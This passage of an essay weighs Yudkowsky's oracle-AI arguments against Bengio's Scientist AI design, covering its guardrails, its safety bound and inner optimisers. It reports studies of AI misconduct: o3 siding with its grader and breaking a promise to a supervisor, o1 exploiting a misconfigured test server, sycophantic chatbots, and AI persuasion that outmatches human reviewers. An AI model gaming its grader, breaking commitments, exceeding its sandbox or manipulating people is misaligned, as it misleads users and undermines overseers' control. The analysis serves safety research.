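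Engineers usually save several versions of a model during training and keep the best. Under the rule, they cannot keep a version because its forecasts proved most accurate after release, since those forecasts could have come true by causing the events they predicted, such as bank runs. They have to judge each version by how well it fits a fixed set of data. They may still train the Predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers, and if they later observe those effects, they may add them as ordinary records to the data for a new training run. It would be harder to stop customers from abandoning a predictor whose forecasts fail, which also selects predictors by the consequences of their forecasts.

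The 2026 paper also states the rule mathematically. Training obeys the rule if it treats the relabelled Predictor exactly as it treats the original, for every relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. One such relabelling swaps heads and tails in every future coin toss.

In the paper's example, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line at each tick. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast if that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a Predictor could steer the marker without ever being inaccurate. A Predictor that steers towards +5 from both sides lacks mirror symmetry, because its mirror image steers towards −5. A Predictor that steers towards 0 is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that symmetry does not protect against it.

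Another gap is that the rule applies to the training process, not to the finished Predictor. Symmetric training could still produce a Predictor that steers towards +5, as long as it was equally likely to produce one that steers towards −5. The rule therefore doesn't guarantee a Predictor without goals, and the argument also depends on Predictors with goals being rare.

### Withholding an answer

A Predictor with no interest in consequences would happily help a poisoner. The designers therefore surround it with ordinary software that checks each answer before releasing it. They first specify a harmful event H. The software then has the Predictor estimate how likely H is if the user gets the answer and how likely it is if the user doesn't, and it withholds the answer when

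log-odds of H with the answer − log-odds of H without it ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. In LawZero's example, a user enters the statement that a certain procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives this a probability of 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance of harm if the user learns that figure, so the user gets only the word "noprediction". If the chance of harm without the answer were 1% (an invented figure), the answer would raise the odds of harm from 1:99 to 3:7, or about 42 times.

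The software also handles self-fulfilling forecasts. It should release a forecast only if the Predictor would still make the same forecast after taking the release into account. In the bank example, both 40% and 99% meet this condition, and the software may choose 40% because releasing it does less harm. People can inspect the written rule it uses to choose between them.

This is close to the oracle Yudkowsky described to Peter in the 2008 comments. It also avoids the infinite penalty, since it uses a finite threshold and counts only the harm an answer adds. But somebody still has to define what counts as harm. If H meant "any physical effect", the guardrail would never withhold anything, for the same reason that a finite penalty on all effects changes nothing.

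Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of H to the designers. They concede that a definition able to withstand optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", the problem of making an AI pursue what people intend. That sounds much like FAI-completeness. They reply that H needn't be perfect, because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use it. The 2025 proposal adds that the guardrail can consider several interpretations of "harm" and refuse if any plausible one is violated. I expect this to work tolerably for questions from ordinary users, who don't search systematically for gaps in the definition. But a powerful agent whose plans must pass the guardrail would search for plans that pass, and some would do so because H overlooks something.

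Answers that each look harmless can also add up to a large risk. If each answer raised the odds of H by 1% and the effects compounded, 1,000 answers would multiply the odds by about 21,000. The 2026 paper therefore separately assumes that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable if the Predictor were ideal.

### The bound

Bengio and colleagues' main safety argument resembles Yudkowsky's argument that good answers are rare, but it is about disasters. They argue that causing a complicated disaster requires many coordinated wrong answers, that such combinations are extremely rare, and that nothing in the training steers towards them.

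They call a Predictor dangerous if its use behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit. Training loss measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the ideal ones, given the data. Sort randomly initialised Predictors into narrow bands according to their loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band. C_bad is a limit on how many times training can multiply the share in a band. The theorem is that at every step of training

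probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The bound holds because training multiplies the share of dangerous Predictors within each band by at most C_bad. That share starts at no more than R_shell, so it ends at no more than C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average of these shares, so it can't exceed C_bad × R_shell.

As an invented example, if R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The bound would also be 1 if R_shell were one in a hundred and C_bad were 100.

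The argument therefore depends on two numbers that, as Bengio and colleagues say, nobody can compute directly in practice. Researchers could show that R_shell isn't small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't confirm that it is small. Sampling is especially hard among accurate Predictors, where it matters most, because hardly any random network predicts well.

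An example in the paper suggests how small R_shell might be. A Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm to 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgements about each of them. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20000. The paper gives this only as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. But the estimate does, and an inner optimiser would make the errors correlated. If one accurate Predictor in a million contained a process that aimed at H, that process could supply all 10,000 errors, and R_shell would be at least about one in a million.

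### Is an inner optimiser excluded?

In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined a search through programs that selects a self-improving AI because that AI predicts past data best. Consequence-invariant training doesn't rule out this result, because the search selects the program for its fit to the data, not for its effects on the world.

The 2025 Scientist AI proposal gives two reasons to expect few hidden agents. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" would make a theory 1,024 times less probable before any data is seen, and a network that spends computation on plotting has less left for prediction. These are good arguments against an agent that contributes nothing to prediction, but the agent in Yudkowsky's example did contribute. A theory offsets the whole penalty if it predicts the full dataset ten bits better, which is a tiny improvement when spread over billions of records.

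The 2026 paper adds a component that explains predictions through statements in ordinary language, each with its own probability. An agent that influenced the answers would either appear in these explanations or cause errors that training penalises. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a complete safeguard, since a network may have beliefs that such statements can't express. They write that an inner optimiser could still give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety, but argue that this would be rare, for the same reasons as any other dangerous Predictor. The design therefore assumes that inner optimisers are rare but does not exclude them.

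By design, the theorem also doesn't cover people who deliberately misuse an honest Predictor, agents that someone builds on top of it, or honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power. For example, if nothing in the data indicates that a cheap drug has a terrible side effect, the guardrail will let the recipe through, and the users will be in the position that Yudkowsky described in 2008.

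### Turning the predictor into an agent

That last omission matters because Bengio now wants to build such agents. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, he said he had extended the mathematics to an agent with the same kind of guarantees. The agent would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose accordingly. The July 2026 paper, published after the interview, doesn't include this extension.

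The construction is very similar to the "master" program that worried Tallinn in 2011. One way a user might turn Scientist AI into a dangerous agent, according to the 2025 proposal, is to ask it repeatedly what an agent would do and have software carry out the answers. The proposal also warns that choosing highly rated plans might mimic reward maximisation. Bengio answers that the agent and its guardrail would be the same model, so neither would be trying to outwit the other. That removes one source of trouble, but a search can exploit the guardrail's errors without trying to. If the Predictor wrongly approved one harmful action in a million, an agent that considered ten million harmful actions would find about ten that had been approved, and would pick one of them if its predicted result was the best.

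Commercial and military pressure is the main reason for wanting an agent. Linch, a commenter on the interview, compared an oracle that tells soldiers where to aim with a machine that shoots, and expected the machine that shoots to win. Linch still saw great value in an oracle that could tell people their plan for a superintelligence had an 88.5% chance of ending in doom. Michael Dickens replied that many people wouldn't ask the oracle, and that others would go ahead anyway because they feared reckless rivals would overtake them.

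### Critics, replies and citations

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* cites "Yudkowsky's blog posts from over ten years ago" on why tool AI doesn't solve the problem, but doesn't name any of them. In its example, a user asks how to cure cancer and receives a list of steps, one of which is to build an agent. The guardrail is meant to catch such an answer, but it can do so only if the Predictor detects the danger and H covers it.

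The same critic argues that an AI can't learn causes just by observing, because a correlation fits several causal explanations, and that a system which never acts will therefore fall behind. A commenter replied that causes generally precede their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly, so the system has a lot of evidence about them. No reply from Bengio or his co-authors appears there, but their papers answer part of the objection, more on learning causes than on falling behind. In the 2025 proposal, people run the experiments and give the system the results as data. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues allow searches and other tools, provided that separate, inspectable software controls them.

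Neither Scientist AI paper cites *Dreams of Friendliness*. The 2025 proposal cites Yudkowsky once, for his 2002 page on the AI-box experiment, to support the claim that a confined AI can still act through the people who talk to it. The 2026 paper doesn't cite him. Both papers cite later work on oracles by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, and the 2025 proposal also cites Armstrong and O'Rorke when it suggests asking the Predictor about a world in which its output has no influence. The argument from rarity and the oracle that can refuse to answer resemble ideas in *Dreams of Friendliness*. Yudkowsky's ideas may have reached Bengio indirectly through Bostrom, who had been discussing oracles with Yudkowsky for years, but the citations don't establish this.

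## Where the views part, and what AI systems now show

When Yudkowsky and Karnofsky argued about tool AI in 2012, nobody had a machine that could answer questions on almost any subject. Hundreds of millions of people now use one every week, and researchers can run experiments on such machines. The results bear on four disagreements: whether an AI needs goals to give strong answers, whether it will do what people mean, whether a human reader is much of a safeguard, and whether developers will stop at building systems that only answer questions.

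### Do strong answers require goals?

Today's chatbots start out as predictors of text, rather as Legg proposed. This first stage, called pretraining, does not reward the model for its effects on the world, yet the resulting model can translate, summarise and write working programs. It does so without having gathered its own data or rewritten its own code, which the 2008 post treated as subgoals that come with answering questions. This counts in favour of Legg and Karnofsky.

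In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argued that predicting a text can be far harder than writing it. A hash function turns a text into a string of characters in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can write down a hash followed by the text that produced it, but a predictor that sees the hash first would have to reverse the function to predict the text. To predict a scientific paper, it would have to work out results that the scientists had already seen when they wrote them down. Training on human text can therefore keep rewarding improvement well past the human level. Yudkowsky is right about the task, but one can accept this and still think, as Bengio does, that a superhuman predictor need not steer anything.

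Yudkowsky had addressed steering more directly in a 2021 discussion with Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI. Ngo raised the possibility of systems that only answer hypothetical questions about how to achieve something. Yudkowsky replied that most of the danger lies in the search for plans that work. He added that a trivial outer program could turn such a planner into an agent, which had also worried Tallinn in 2011.

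Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a more concrete argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). After pretraining, companies now use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They argue that rewarding a model for solving hard problems also makes it more persistent in getting round obstacles. In one of their examples, a security exercise, OpenAI's model o1 had to retrieve a secret text from a server that had never started because of a fault in the test. The model found a misconfigured service on the testing system and used it to start the server and print the text.

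Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model pursue the grader's approval. This is hard to measure, because a model that follows its grader and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers some feature f and developers who prefer the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. With R as the share of attempts that show f,

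gap = R(grader wants f, developers want the opposite) − R(developers want f, grader wants the opposite).

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They ran this test on four saved versions from a single training run of o3, a successor to o1. On coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, later versions sided more with the grader on average across 14 sets of tasks. This trend was strong on some sets and doubtful on others. The versions' behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and developers.

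A further test made the model promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its work. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finished work and OpenAI leaders who demanded honesty, a late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% when the roles were reversed. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The odds of a broken promise were therefore higher when the grader was said to favour finished work, by a factor of about 2 for the early version and about 68 for the late one. The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so its behaviour changed mostly because it learned that the grader valued honesty.

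In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traced unintended goals to both stages of training. Bengio had already argued that models pick up goals from the people they imitate. He now adds that reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to reward, and that the finished system keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal, so a system can come to pursue them without anybody asking it to. Bengio and colleagues call the result "learned implicit agency".

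Bengio therefore blames the way companies train their models, and expects different training to remove the problem. Yudkowsky blames the abilities themselves, because any system that can achieve a very hard result can also get around people. The o3 experiment fits both views. It shows that rewarding results can produce goal-seeking that nobody specified, but not that good answers require goal-seeking, since Højmark and colleagues had no equally able model trained without such rewards to compare. They also studied one run of one model family, without safety training, and mostly on short programming tasks.

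No one has yet shown that a predictor trained as Bengio proposes can match the best reward-trained models at original research. If one did so without any sign of steering, strong answers at that level would not require goals. Yudkowsky could still say that goal-seeking starts to help only at some higher level of ability, which no experiment on weaker systems can rule out. If such predictors always fell short until someone rewarded them for results, his view would look much stronger.

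### Will an AI do what people mean?

In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky doubted that an AI would share its makers' category of "the way the programmers meant them". Chatbots now understand what most requests mean, including badly worded ones. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, argued that GPT-4 could judge whether an outcome was good or bad about as well as an ordinary person. Its answers therefore gave people something close to an explicit function for human values, which Yudkowsky and his colleagues had seemed to regard as very hard to obtain. Barnett's point was that a usable function had arrived early, in a system far from superintelligent. He did not accuse them of predicting that a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

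Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread him. He said he had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making the AI pursue them. An AI can have an accurate model of what people want and still act toward other goals.

Barnett is right that part of the 2008 case has weakened. *Magical Categories* warned that a system trained on examples may draw its boundaries in strange places, and language models have learned human boundaries fairly well for the kinds of cases that people write about. But if developers use GPT-4's judgement as Barnett's function and reward another AI for outcomes that GPT-4 approves of, GPT-4 becomes a grader. As the o3 experiment shows, the second AI may then learn to pursue GPT-4's approval, which differs from what people value wherever GPT-4 makes a mistake.

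The o3 experiment also offers an unusually clear case of a model understanding what people want without pursuing it. In one transcript, the late version recalls from its documents that OpenAI's leaders treat any broken commitment as a failure. It then considers how a grader would probably score the task, promises not to use the tool, and uses it. Another transcript comes from a version that had seen none of the invented documents. The user asks for an odd number, but accompanying data shows that the grader rewards even ones, and the model disregards the user. Højmark and colleagues chose these transcripts for their clarity, so the examples don't show how common such reasoning is. The broken promises were common, though only in a conflict that the researchers had set up.

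Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to tell users what pleases them rather than what is accurate, is a milder failure found in commercial products. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of eleven leading models with those of people. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly.

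Bengio attributes sycophancy to the raters, who often score pleasing text above true text. On this account, the models understand the questions well enough but pursue approval. The participants' ratings complicate this, because someone who asks for advice after a quarrel may want both the truth and some reassurance, and a model that only reassures them still provides part of what they wanted. Sycophancy is therefore weaker evidence for Yudkowsky than the broken promises, where the model acted against a plain commitment.

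None of this addresses the harder part of problem 7, in which a superintelligence divides the world into categories that humans have never discovered. Chatbots learned their categories from human writing, and researchers can test them only on cases that humans can judge. One useful finding would be a way to identify, from a model's internal workings, which considerations determine its actions. Researchers could then check whether these considerations match the model's answers about what people want, and whether they still match as the model's knowledge outgrows people's. A gap of zero in the promise test would be weaker evidence, because Højmark and colleagues warn that more advanced models may detect that someone has planted their beliefs.

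### Does it help that a human reads the answer first?

Karnofsky's tool does nothing until a person has read its advice and approved it. For years, the main evidence that an AI could persuade that person was Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment. There is now evidence from experiments with thousands of participants.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader without knowing whether it was a human or an AI, and then rated the proposal again. The AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary people, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international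 competition. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. After the researchers used the same AI to coach them, the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points.

The lead vanished only when the researchers held the AI to human speed and message length, which reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation (a correlation of 0.05). In the fourth study, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21p and professional canvassers by 7p.

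The effects on opinion faded. Among participants the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This suggests a simple precaution for an oracle's users: waiting before they act on anything irreversible, though they may not have time if the question is urgent.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found a much smaller effect in more natural conditions. They assigned 3,160 people to three groups: one used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by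 21. Since a chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation, the researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly finds no evidence of strong AI persuasion outside studies.

This is reassuring about elections but much less so about oracles, because people who consult an oracle have chosen the subject, want an answer, and read it attentively. Their situation is closer to the open conversation than to the covert one. The covert result is relevant to a different danger, that an oracle could slip arguments for its own release into answers on other subjects. The figure of 1 point is mildly encouraging about that danger.

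*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to the oracle's situation. Participants answered questions on physics, probability and logic, discussed five of them with an AI adviser, and could then change their answers. The adviser always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation soon learned whether to trust their adviser. The reliable adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable adviser persuaded participants 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. The questions were hard (students in an earlier test got only 47% of them right with two options to choose from), but people who ask an oracle about things they can't work out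 themselves are in much the same position.

A human reader is therefore some protection when the truth comes out quickly, as with a route or a repair, but little when it comes out late or never. Changing the AI may help more than warning the reader. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued for or against it. Arguments against the theories were not consistently more persuasive than arguments for them, but telling the AI to give only accurate information made it much less persuasive when it argued for them. Evidence on warnings is mixed. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy belief made no detectable difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosure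 reduced persuasion on policy questions in an experiment where some participants saw the chatbot's actual instructions beforehand.

All these experiments set an AI of 2025 or 2026 against individual members of the public, with little at stake. They can't show how a team of specialists would fare against a system far more capable than they are. A better test would give expert reviewers AI-written plans, some with serious flaws known to the researchers, and let the AI argue for every plan. Karnofsky's safeguard would deserve trust if reviewers kept finding the flaws as the models improved, but if they found fewer with each new model, Yudkowsky could reasonably expect the decline to continue. The test would still leave out flaws that no human can recognise, because the researchers would have to know about a flaw to plant it.

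### Will developers stop at answers?

In a comment on *Dreams of Friendliness*, Tim Tyler raised an objection that applies even if someone can build a safe oracle. He wrote that advice "keeps humans in the loop", which makes it a very slow way to affect the world. He thought anyone who relied on an oracle would probably be overrun by an army of robots belonging to somebody with a different strategy. Another commenter thought that the advice itself would lead people away from oracles. If asked how to harvest grain more efficiently, an oracle may well tell you to build a robot and supply the program to run it.

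One reader answered that Friendly AI is doomed anyway if researchers won't cooperate, and that if they will, they can agree to build only oracles. But an agreement to build only oracles is harder to keep than one to build Friendly AI. A Friendly AI would do work such as harvesting grain, while people restricted to oracles would have to keep doing that work themselves, so each member would always be tempted to leave the agreement.

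Gwern Branwen developed the point, partly on economic grounds, in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. If human review takes up a share h of the time a process needs, then even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/h. Suppose a job takes nine hours of machine work and one hour of review. Once the machine needs only nine minutes, review takes 87% of the total time, which gives the firm a strong reason to drop it. Branwen's historical case is chess played by humans and computers together. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

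Branwen also argues that agents will think better than tools. A system that chooses which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to compute can learn more from the same resources than one that takes what it is given. Branwen adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can decline to act whenever acting doesn't help. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when to decline, which is a large assumption where safety is concerned. Some of the choices that improve thinking, such as which part of a text to examine, take place entirely inside the computation, so a tool could make them without affecting anything outside it.

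Events have favoured Tyler and Branwen. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it only wrote replies. By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were selling agents that browse websites, edit files and run code. Bengio now describes training models to act through software tools as a regular part of their development, and he was writing after a summer in which agents had escaped containment to cheat on their assigned tasks. Jones and colleagues note that most messages to ChatGPT still ask for information or practical guidance. But companies that already had a hugely successful question-answering product built agents as well, contrary to Karnofsky's expectation that tools would be the default.

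This is evidence about incentives, but Yudkowsky's claim was about design. He argued that an oracle that works as intended requires most of the theory of Friendly AI. That could be false even if every company sold agents, because a safe oracle might be easy to build and still lose in the market. Branwen's argument about intelligence does bear on design, because it gives a reason why the best answers might come from systems that act. Researchers could test it by giving two otherwise identical systems the same computing power, letting one choose its own experiments and having people choose the other's, and comparing their discoveries.

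The commercial question is harder to settle because developers' current behaviour reflects current laws and risks. They might choose differently after a disaster, or under a treaty that their rivals also obeyed. A company would provide telling evidence if it had a profitable agent ready, judged it unsafe, and sold only the agent's answers for years while competitors sold agents.
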